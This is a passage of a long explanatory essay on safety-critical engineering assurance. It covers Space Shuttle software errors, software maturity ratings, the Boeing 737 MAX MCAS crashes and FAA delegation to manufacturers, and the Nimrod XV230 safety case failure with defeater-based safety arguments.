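The first error in the table appeared while the crew of the second flight was practising an emergency landing in Spain. The program started a task, stopped partway through setting it up, and then started again with an invalid value. It jumped to an unrelated part of the code and entered an endless loop. All four computers did the same, but the backup took over successfully.

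The team then searched for similar mistakes in all code that needed several passes to finish a task. That search should have found the thruster error, which was the same kind of mistake. Someone apparently looked at the right variable but dismissed the problem because the requirements for aborts were confusing. The thruster error stayed in the software for more than four years after the first error was discovered. Searching for similar errors is a good practice, but it depends on reviewers understanding what the program is supposed to do.

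A seventh error came closer to causing a disaster. On 26 June 1984 the Shuttle Discovery aborted its launch seconds before lift-off, with its engines running. The team later realised that two parts of the program could delay the commands for dropping the boosters and the fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of this at one in six. After the software tried to drop the boosters, the crew would have had only four seconds to switch to the backup. Engineers at first believed the hardware could tolerate the delay but asked for a test anyway. Only hours before the next launch attempt, the test showed that it couldn't, and NASA postponed the launch to fix the software.

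Five of the six errors in the table were found between March 1986 and April 1988, while the Shuttle was grounded after the Challenger accident. The team used the time to recheck old code, partly because it was preparing for new computers. After flights resumed in September 1988, nobody found another potentially fatal error in software that had already flown, even though changes and testing continued until 2011. This is good evidence that the team had removed most such errors. None of the six had shown up in flight, because each needed a rare combination of events to trigger it.

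### What the checks missed

The National Research Council's 1993 committee thought the process was very good but had gaps. Reviewers paid little attention to unusual situations such as hardware failures and crew mistakes, and every error in the table involved such a situation. They also checked the code against the requirements without asking whether the requirements were right.

This second gap showed in 1992, when the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to meet a stranded Intelsat communications satellite and its software failed to produce an answer the crew needed. The program mixed numbers of different precision, so a calculation never settled on a result. IBM could say its code was correct, because the requirements specified the precision.

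Intermetrics might have caught this error. It had built a tool that found over 3,400 places where the software mixed precisions, but to save money the NASA board limited detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. The National Research Council objected that the outside testers got their budget and instructions from the programme they were checking, a problem that NASA's later technical authority was meant to address. NASA had planned to drop these testers, who cost $3.2 million a year, and kept them only after the committee protested.

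### How risky was the software?

NASA later estimated the risk of each flight with the benefit of 30 years' experience. Orr quotes the results from NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression*.

| Flight | Chance of losing crew and vehicle from any cause | Chance of a catastrophic software error on ascent |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1981 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 600 |
| STS-133, 2011 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 4,400 |

Software risk and total risk both fell by a factor of seven, so software made up about 2% of the total in both 1981 and 2011. The software probably improved by more than a factor of seven, because the 1981 figure counts only cases in which the ejection seats also failed to save the crew, and the Shuttle no longer had ejection seats in 2011.

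These figures come from a model. By the calculation in the opening section, the Shuttle's 135 flights without a software disaster show only that the average risk per flight was probably below one in 45. But if the estimate for 2011 is roughly right, one of the most careful software teams in the world was still far from aviation's target. Aviation guidance allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure in a full hour, and a risk of one in 4,400 during an ascent of about ten minutes is over 200,000 times higher.

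### Trying to require good software

The Shuttle team's methods didn't come from a NASA standard. The 1993 committee was surprised to learn that NASA gave its contractors no guidelines for developing or checking software. Each company wrote its own, and some kept them secret from the others. Mixing numerical precisions caused trouble on the Intelsat mission. Rockwell's rules required a written justification for some mixing of this kind, while IBM's rules didn't mention it.

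The US military issued DOD-STD-2167A in 1988. The standard set out the stages of a software project, from requirements through design and coding to testing, and required formal reviews and a long list of documents from the contractor. A contractor could deliver all of these documents on time and still write bad code. Project managers could drop requirements that didn't suit their projects, but critics complained that the standard still encouraged paperwork and made it awkward to revise a design after building part of the system.

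In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to state what they needed a product to do and to rely on commercial standards where possible. Programmes now needed special permission to impose most military standards. The Pentagon had almost finished a replacement for DOD-STD-2167A, which it issued that December as MIL-STD-498. The new standard was more flexible about the order of work and the form of the documents, but it was meant only as a stopgap, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1998 in favour of a commercial standard. The move to commercial standards was part of a wider effort to make military purchasing cheaper, so it is weak evidence of whether the military software standards had reduced defects.

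### Rating the contractor

The military could also judge the companies themselves, using the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the Defense Department, published the model in 1991. Assessors interviewed staff, read project records and gave the organisation a maturity level.

| Level | What the organisation does |
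|---|---|
| 1 | Works without a consistent process, so success depends on individuals |
| 2 | Plans and tracks each project well enough to repeat earlier successes |
| 3 | Uses a standard process across its projects |
| 4 | Measures its process and products and uses the numbers to control them |
| 5 | Uses the measurements to prevent defects and keep improving the process |

Level 5 describes an organisation much like the Shuttle team. Fishman says the institute based its standards partly on watching that team work, so the team's top rating can't confirm that the model identifies good software developers. In 1996 only four organisations in the world had reached Level 5, and almost 70% were at Levels 1 and 2.

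A maturity level is evidence about an organisation's process. The model sets no maximum number of defects, so an organisation that starts with terrible software can reach Level 5 if it measures its defects and works systematically to reduce them.

### Do higher ratings mean fewer defects?

The best-known study, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), examined 30 software products from one large technology company and found that products made with more mature processes had higher quality. It also found that these projects needed less time and effort overall, because having fewer defects to fix saved more work than the extra process added. If this holds elsewhere, a company would benefit from improving its process even if no customer asked for a rating.

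Studying one company helps because its projects share an employer and probably many habits. But better managers might produce both a mature process and good software, and 30 products are too few to rule out many such explanations. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, also linked process improvement to higher quality and less effort, but it isn't an independent check.

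Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations, all rated Level 5. They found that most factors previously thought to determine effort, quality and speed mattered less in these projects. This suggests that a mature process makes results more predictable, which is valuable to a buyer. But the sample included no lower-rated projects, so it can't show directly how much better Level 5 is.

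At another software centre, defect rates and productivity improved steadily over 14 years, regardless of what the centre was doing to meet the model's requirements for Levels 2 and 3. Projects that followed those requirements more closely didn't have significantly fewer defects, although the centre did get faster and better at estimating effort after its improvement programme began. Such steady improvement can mislead researchers who compare a company's early, low-rated projects with its later, high-rated ones. The later software may be better simply because the programmers have more experience and better tools.

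### What a Level 5 certificate leaves out

The Shuttle team's history shows that a good process may suit only some kinds of work. In November 1999 NASA approved a new function to screen commands sent from laptops to the Shuttle's cargo. It was the largest change to that part of the software in over a decade. Ogletree reports that the team delivered it two months late and that more errors than expected reached the testers, who caught many of them before release. By a standard measure, one module was three times as complex as any other in the program.

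The team had spent years perfecting a process for small changes to a program it knew well, and Ogletree blames much of the trouble on using that process for something large and new. The failure was mild by the standards of the software industry, but a buyer who wanted a new system from a Level 5 contractor could run into the same problem and would not be able to foresee it from the certificate.

A rating also covers only the part of the company that the assessors examined. The Shuttle team belonged to IBM until 1994, then to Loral and later to Lockheed Martin. Any owner of a Level 5 team can truthfully advertise it when bidding for unrelated work that a different division will do. Even within the rated division, assessors see only some of the projects, and the people who worked on those may have left by the time a contract starts. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software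 System (PASS) Success Legacy*, says that even the Shuttle team had unstable staffing and low morale, especially from 1993 to 1998. Its low error rate in the later 1990s suggests that the process helped it cope, but a weaker team might not have done as well.

Ratings become less informative once contracts depend on them. In 1999 the Pentagon told its largest programmes to look for contractors at Level 3 or the equivalent. This gave companies a reason to seek a rating even if they had no interest in better software.

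Suppose ten teams earn a high maturity rating because they want to reduce defects, and they average one defect per thousand lines. A study would find that highly rated teams produce excellent software. Then buyers start to demand the rating, and forty ordinary teams obtain it by writing the right procedures and preparing their staff for the interviews. If those teams keep working as before, with five defects per thousand lines, the average for rated teams rises to 4.2. This could happen even if the assessors never changed their criteria and the original study was accurate about the first ten teams.

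A team that seeks a rating for the money can still benefit, since it may find the defect counts it starts collecting for the assessor useful. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether this happened. The buyer would learn more by asking the people who will do the work how many defects customers found after delivery, per thousand changed lines, on their past projects of similar size and novelty. The Shuttle team could have answered from its database. A bidder might falsify such records, as the Bradken foundry did with its steel tests, so the buyer should also have someone else test a sample of the delivered code.

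## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that met the wrong requirement

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of the 737 airliner that entered service in 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, two crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people aboard. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it. Boeing's mistakes were in deciding how MCAS should behave and in judging how dangerous it would be if it acted at the wrong time.

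### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. When the angle of attack was high, meaning the wing met the air at a steep angle, the engines tended to push the nose up further. That is dangerous because a wing stalls, or loses lift, if the angle gets too steep. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this tendency. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains that Boeing needed MCAS to satisfy the handling rules and to make the MAX fly so much like its predecessor that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

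MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise the nose by pulling the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser's rear edge. To avoid having to keep pulling, they "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the sequence:

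1. With the autopilot off and the wing flaps up, MCAS compared the angle of attack with a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from either could trigger MCAS.
2. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position.
4. If the pilots used their trim switches, MCAS stopped. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they finished, MCAS started again.

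With a working sensor, lowering the nose lowers the reading and MCAS stops. If the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the reading may stay above the threshold however far the nose drops, so MCAS keeps starting again. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots trimmed back only 2 degrees after each full movement, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of position after four rounds, and they would have to pull much harder to stay level.

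### Three flights with a faulty sensor

In October 2018 Lion Air's mechanics in Bali replaced a MAX's left sensor with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high. The installation test should have exposed the error, but the engineer didn't write down the readings, so KNKT couldn't establish what the test had shown. The US Navy would not certify a submarine repair if the test readings were missing from the record.

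On the next flight, to Jakarta, a stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off onwards, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, with help from an off-duty pilot who warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain then switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain reported the false speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning or the trim problem. Mechanics flushed the air-pressure tubes and released the aircraft.

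Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning, 29 October, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to switch off the electric trim if this happened and leave it off. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest they turned the trim back on about half a minute before impact. They used it twice, briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

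### A hazard rating that relied on the pilots

Boeing had considered in 2012 what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. After simulator tests, it rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing chose this rating before tracing what could cause the hazard, and the rating meant it didn't have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens if each component fails. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have identified the danger from a single failure.

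The simulator tests also left out most of what the pilots would face. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had no stall warning and no alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The rating depended on assumptions about pilots that turned out to be wrong.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would easily recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself | The crew flying to Jakarta took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem |
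| Pilots would respond within three seconds | Lion Air's pilots pulled the column within about three seconds, but the captain of flight 610 once took eight seconds to use the trim switches |
| Pilots would promptly trim away the extra force | Near the end of flight 610 the force on the column reached 103 pounds; the rules allow 75, and only briefly |
| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The crew of flight 610 did not; the Ethiopian crew switched off the trim with the aircraft still out of balance |

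The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It didn't analyse the pilots' own actions. Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models, so the NTSB asked the FAA to have other airliners reassessed. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that there was no good way to assess human error in a new design.

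Boeing should have taken warning from its own records, which show 27 reports of the stall warning going off during or shortly after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. Some of these may have had causes other than a bad angle-of-attack sensor, but there were enough that false readings were probably a normal part of running a large fleet. Such a reading was alarming but manageable on older 737s, whereas on the MAX it could also trigger MCAS.

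### Four times the movement

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it needed to move the stabiliser further to have the same effect. The maximum movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, though at high speed it stayed at about 0.65. Boeing kept the "major" rating because it considered high speed the worst case, and little had changed there.

That reasoning is plausible for a single activation, but much weaker for repeated ones. The stabiliser normally moves at 0.27 degrees per second, so the original movement took about two seconds and the new one about nine. Each activation that the pilots failed to counter fully could now leave the aircraft much further out of trim. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation, but decided it was no worse than a single one because pilots would correct the trim each time.

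Investigators give conflicting accounts of how well Boeing tested the change. One passage of KNKT's report says that pilots tried the new maximum in a simulator and rated it "minor", while another says that nobody simulated it. The NTSB says that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator. But no account suggests that the pilots faced repeated activations together with the alerts from a bad sensor.

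KNKT listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary of the findings in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing set events in motion, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that the report confirmed both an unsafe design and inadequate FAA oversight (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, also blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance.

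### Correct code in an unsafe aircraft

Suppose a tester gives MCAS a reading of 74.5 degrees with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The code makes the stabiliser push the nose down, as required, so the test passes. The code would also pass the strictest tests in DO-178. The aircraft needed code to compare the two sensors, but coverage rules apply only to code that has been written. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but "egregious" failure to validate requirements.

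Other software on the MAX did fail to match its description. Boeing had certified the aircraft with an alert that would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But a subcontractor's software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air hadn't. Boeing noticed after the MAX entered service, decided that safety wasn't affected, and put off the fix until the next software update. KNKT thinks the alert would probably have led the mechanics in Jakarta to the faulty sensor. Verification therefore failed too, which somewhat weakens Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from such a failure, although the alert wouldn't have stopped MCAS.

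Missing code is a common problem in aerospace. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. Most involved spacecraft or their launchers. The categories below overlap.

| What the study found | Share of the 55 incidents |
|---|---|
| The software gave a wrong output instead of stopping | 85% |
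| Additional code could have prevented the incident | 40% |
| The cause was an ordinary programming error | 18% |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem | 16% |

Of the seven incidents that clearly involved aircraft in flight, six were cases of missing code and none was an ordinary programming error. Prokop doesn't estimate what share of the errors testing missed, but notes in slides for a NASA workshop (Prokop, 2024) that even fully tested code can hide this kind of error. The study recommends testing beyond the requirements, with faulty inputs and unusual situations.

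These percentages are rough. With hindsight, someone can think of extra code that would have prevented almost any accident. An earlier version of the study, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), reported missing code in 30% of 47 incidents. Prokop also classes the MAX among problems that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is hard to accept, given KNKT's view that a standard analysis could have found the problem.

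Programming errors may also be rare in the list because testing is good at removing them before flight. But in 1993 Robyn Lutz analysed errors that testers had found in the software of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and the safety-related ones came most often from requirements. So requirements seem to be a major source of dangerous errors even before testing has removed the programming errors.

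### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

In the 1920s, Congress first let the aviation regulator delegate certification work. Under the present scheme, which Boeing joined in 2009, a manufacturer appoints some of its own employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf. KNKT cites a 2011 government audit that found such employees had made about 90% of the decisions on whether one new aircraft met the rules.

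The FAA is supposed to deal directly with anything critical to safety, but it relies heavily on manufacturers to identify what is critical. Besides sparing Boeing further analysis, the "major" rating therefore probably drew the FAA's attention away from MCAS. In 2021 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

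Foreign regulators didn't catch the problem either. Indonesia sent a team of four to Boeing for ten days in April 2017, and the briefings mentioned MCAS. The team added nine requirements, on matters such as bilingual signs and where to put a bomb found on board, but none on MCAS. Having several regulators adds less protection when they all learn about an aircraft from its manufacturer's briefings.

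*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) makes the best case for delegation to manufacturers. The FAA has too few staff, and even unlimited staff would lack the knowledge that engineers gain by working on a design for years. Even testing whether an engine can survive hitting a bird requires such knowledge. Pilots and the FAA disagreed about whether a faster bird makes the test harder or easier, and the answer depends on how the fan blades slice the bird and then bend. The people best able to settle such questions usually work for the manufacturer.

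The FAA had faced this problem long before the MAX. In 1989 an internal review found that it had delegated nearly all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer because its own staff didn't know the system well enough. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of company designees per FAA certification employee rose from about three to 11. Downer concludes that, in practice, the FAA assesses whether it can trust the people who build the aircraft.

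This defence is only partly convincing for MCAS. Asking what happens if one sensor fails takes far less specialist knowledge than judging a fan blade. But somebody at the FAA still had to pick out MCAS from the aircraft's other systems and know that Boeing had increased its power. Boeing's designees were better placed to do this, but they worked for the company that would bear the cost of any delay. The US Navy's separation of powers is meant to avoid this conflict of interest.

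### What changed

According to Boeing (2019), the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. These changes make the aircraft depend much less on the crew diagnosing a problem quickly. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

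Starting in December 2022, the Act also required newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help pilots decide what to do first. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification at the deadline, and Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

Some evidence suggests that Boeing's designees have become more independent. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the designees' management, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The panel studied safety culture and procedures, so its findings don't show whether designees now catch more design errors.

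The FAA has also started to return the final approval of each new MAX to Boeing. It took over this work in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume the approvals on alternate weeks. The FAA said it was confident that this was safe, but these approvals check whether Boeing has built an aircraft to its design. Both MAXs that crashed would have passed such a check with MCAS working as designed.

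## The Nimrod safety case: how an argument for safety became paperwork

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft, developed from the Comet airliner, that joined the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the fleet 18 months earlier. The people who prepared it had considered the hazard that proved fatal and judged it acceptable, as Boeing's engineers later did with MCAS.

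In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised ten people by name and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

### The fire

XV230 took off at 09:13 GMT and later took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker aircraft. About 90 seconds later, at 11:11, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay at almost the same time, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*. The fire had started low in the fuselage, where the crew couldn't reach it and there were no automatic extinguishers.

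Enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and the recording equipment they had recovered. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct ignited the fuel, according to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The duct ran through a "dry bay", a compartment that is beside a fuel tank but should normally contain no fuel. The source of the fuel is less certain. Haddon-Cave thought it had most probably overflowed during refuelling and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source, but the coroner at the inquest reached a different conclusion.

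Engineers created this hazard in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Both companies later became part of BAE Systems. The ministry hired BAE to write most of the safety case, so BAE's staff were looking for faults in their own firm's earlier designs.

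### An unfinished list of hazards

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case. The work began in April 2001, took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
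|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Carry out the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell the customer how many |
| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage and accept BAE's work, then carry out the third phase | Gave the task to a relatively junior person, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and rated the fatal hazard "tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Act as independent adviser | Sent someone poorly briefed to the key handover meeting, and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

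Open hazards still needed work, and unclassified hazards had no risk rating. Some hazards were both, so between 40% and 70% had at least one of these gaps. For many of them, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that somebody should do "further work".

The danger of fire from the hot-air duct was listed as Hazard H73, but BAE left it open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

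The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and a higher grade would have led to further action. Risk ratings usually combine an accident's severity and likelihood, so a low enough likelihood can make even the loss of an aircraft look acceptable.

The team had good reason to doubt its rating. In November 2004, while the team was still working on the third phase, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called the burst a missed "wake up call".

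Unlike the 787's battery scans, the Nimrod analysis did produce a warning of sorts. Anyone who looked up H73 in BAE's work would have learned that nobody had yet shown the duct to be safe. But the Nimrod had been flying for over 30 years before anyone wrote its safety case, and it kept flying while the case was incomplete, whereas a submarine without its certificate stays on the surface.

### Why nobody stopped it

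Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. If that were true, the safety case would only have recorded what everyone already knew and would not have needed close reading.

The ministry was also short of money and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how a 1998 defence review started years of savings and reorganisation. The organisation that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits, and removed a tier of senior officers who had overseen project leaders on airworthiness. The Nimrod team's leader told the inquiry he had felt "abandoned" when that tier disappeared. A former senior officer said that anyone who wanted promotion had once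 needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of the budget.

The same project leader was responsible for both cutting costs and keeping the aircraft safe, which the US Navy's separation of powers rules out. QinetiQ should have provided an outside check, but it couldn't because it hadn't read the work it was reviewing.

In July 1998, before the savings began, a team of RAF inspectors warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was overstretched, and that keeping old aircraft safe with shrinking resources would need "highly attentive management". The inspectors' concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but the replacement was late, so the ageing aircraft had to keep flying while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for it.

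Haddon-Cave thought these pressures explained some of the project team's failures without excusing them. The pressures explain less about the contractors' conduct, because budget cuts at the ministry didn't require BAE to present unfinished work as complete.

### What the companies said

BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The day after the review came out, in BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised unreservedly. It said it had made improvements since a 2007 inquiry. The statement didn't address the finding that BAE had misled its customer.

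Two weeks later, BAE's chairman answered a question about the Nimrod after giving a lecture on ethical leadership. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) reports that he said the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, and that he would not be blown off course by comments about 19 people. The group was protesting outside the lecture, so it is not a neutral source.

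QinetiQ at first asked for time to study the report, then commissioned Sir Robert Nelson to assess its criticisms. GovConWire (2010) reports that the company appointed a Group Safety Director in April 2010 on his recommendation. QinetiQ's chairman said Nelson had found substantial improvements since 2004 but wanted further improvement.

### How an argument becomes paperwork

Haddon-Cave came to believe that the Nimrod's safety case was typical of military safety cases, and the 2017 speech lists a dozen faults he found in them. Several of these faults make the others worse.

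A safety case starts to go wrong when its authors assume the conclusion. Asked to show that an aircraft is safe, they naturally begin by collecting documents that support that conclusion. For an old aircraft, this means searching through decades of design records, which Haddon-Cave calls archaeology. Those records describe the aircraft as designed and contain little about seals that have aged since. An author who finds a fuel coupling's certificate in the office still has to visit the hangar to learn how often the coupling leaks.

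The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrod fleet was based, could have pointed this out, but none of them took part in the safety case and very few even knew it existed. This defeated the original purpose of a safety case. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 people, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe.

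Length then makes the gaps hard to find. Haddon-Cave complained that trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones, and that consultants padded reports to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, gives the example of a diagram box containing the claim that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log. An official can read the box in five seconds, but checking it means going through the log entry by entry. In the Nimrod's case, that would have shown that four in ten hazards were still open.

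Paying a contractor to deliver a document encourages the same behaviour, because the job is finished when the customer accepts it. Reporting that much of the analysis is unfinished delays acceptance and may start an argument about who pays for the rest. The customer's manager may not want to hear it either, if the project is supposed to save money.

Reviewers are the last defence, and they tend to check what is easiest to check. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a safety case has a hazard log, an approved plan and the right signatures. Finding out whether fuel can reach a hot duct takes an engineer who knows the aircraft. Witnesses had made the same complaint to Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, his next major safety inquiry after Piper Alpha. A former railway inspector said auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.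 Another witness called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Cullen's report on the crash began to appear in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod safety case.

Each participant can also rely on the others to catch mistakes. The Nimrod team accepted BAE's work with QinetiQ's approval, and QinetiQ approved it based on what BAE said at the meetings. On paper, three organisations had checked the analysis, but QinetiQ and the Nimrod team had added almost nothing to BAE's work.

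### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the method itself is the problem. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation, she argued that asking engineers to make the case that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and explain away whatever doesn't fit. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the attitude behind hazard analysis.

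*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that Leveson's paper contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases but doesn't show that they fail. It criticises one statement, which would have been damaging to supporters of safety cases in the offshore oil industry, as unsubstantiated and inconsistent with published data from the North Sea. It also argues that the paper gives too much space to the Nimrod compared with research more favourable to safety cases.

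Wilkinson is right that one notorious failure is weak evidence of how often safety cases fail. The Nimrod case wasn't isolated, though, since Haddon-Cave found the same habits across military safety cases and Cullen's witnesses had found them on the railways. The North Sea data alone can't settle the question either, because the offshore industry changed much else after Piper Alpha. Abandoning safety cases wouldn't remove the bias, because an assessor who already believes an aircraft is safe can be just as lenient with a checklist.

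Haddon-Cave shared much of Leveson's worry and described many safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, but he considered safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed changing who writes them and what they set out to show.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They have since developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, which they also recommend for AI systems. It requires authors to search for defeaters, meaning reasons why the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each one. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, in which they have looked hard enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

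Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of software violating a requirement it supposedly meets. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if a developer keeps careless records of software versions, the tests may all have passed on the wrong version.

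Here is how this might have worked on the Nimrod. Suppose an author writes:

- **Claim:** Fuel is very unlikely to catch fire in the dry bay.
- **Evidence:** The fleet has flown for 30 years without such a fire.

A colleague looking for defeaters asks whether the flying in those 30 years resembles the flying that the aircraft does now. Most of it doesn't, because the Nimrod had no permanent equipment for refuelling in flight until about 1989. Roughly the first 20 years therefore provide very little evidence about fuel overflowing during refuelling in flight. This is an undercutting defeater because it accepts that the record is genuine but shows that most of it isn't relevant to that risk.

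The author now has to count only flights with refuelling. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been 1,000 of them, all without a fire. By the calculation in the opening section, the author could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below 3 in 1,000, or about one fire in 330 refuellings. That limit is too high to justify calling a fire "very unlikely" on an aircraft with a dozen or more people aboard. The author could look for better evidence, for instance by overfilling a tank on the ground and watching where the fuel goes. Without it, the author would have to withdraw the claim and the RAF would have to change the operation. The RAF stopped refuelling Nimrods in flight only after XV230 had burned, as the Ministry of Defence confirmed in its response to the review.

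The method depends on who looks for the defeaters. Some researchers propose expressing confidence as a count, such as "three of four defeaters eliminated". Graydon points out that a dangerous system can still score high if nobody thought of the defeater that matters. An author who believes the aircraft is safe anyway will tend to list doubts that are easy to answer. Ground crew who have mopped up leaking fuel would probably write a more useful list.

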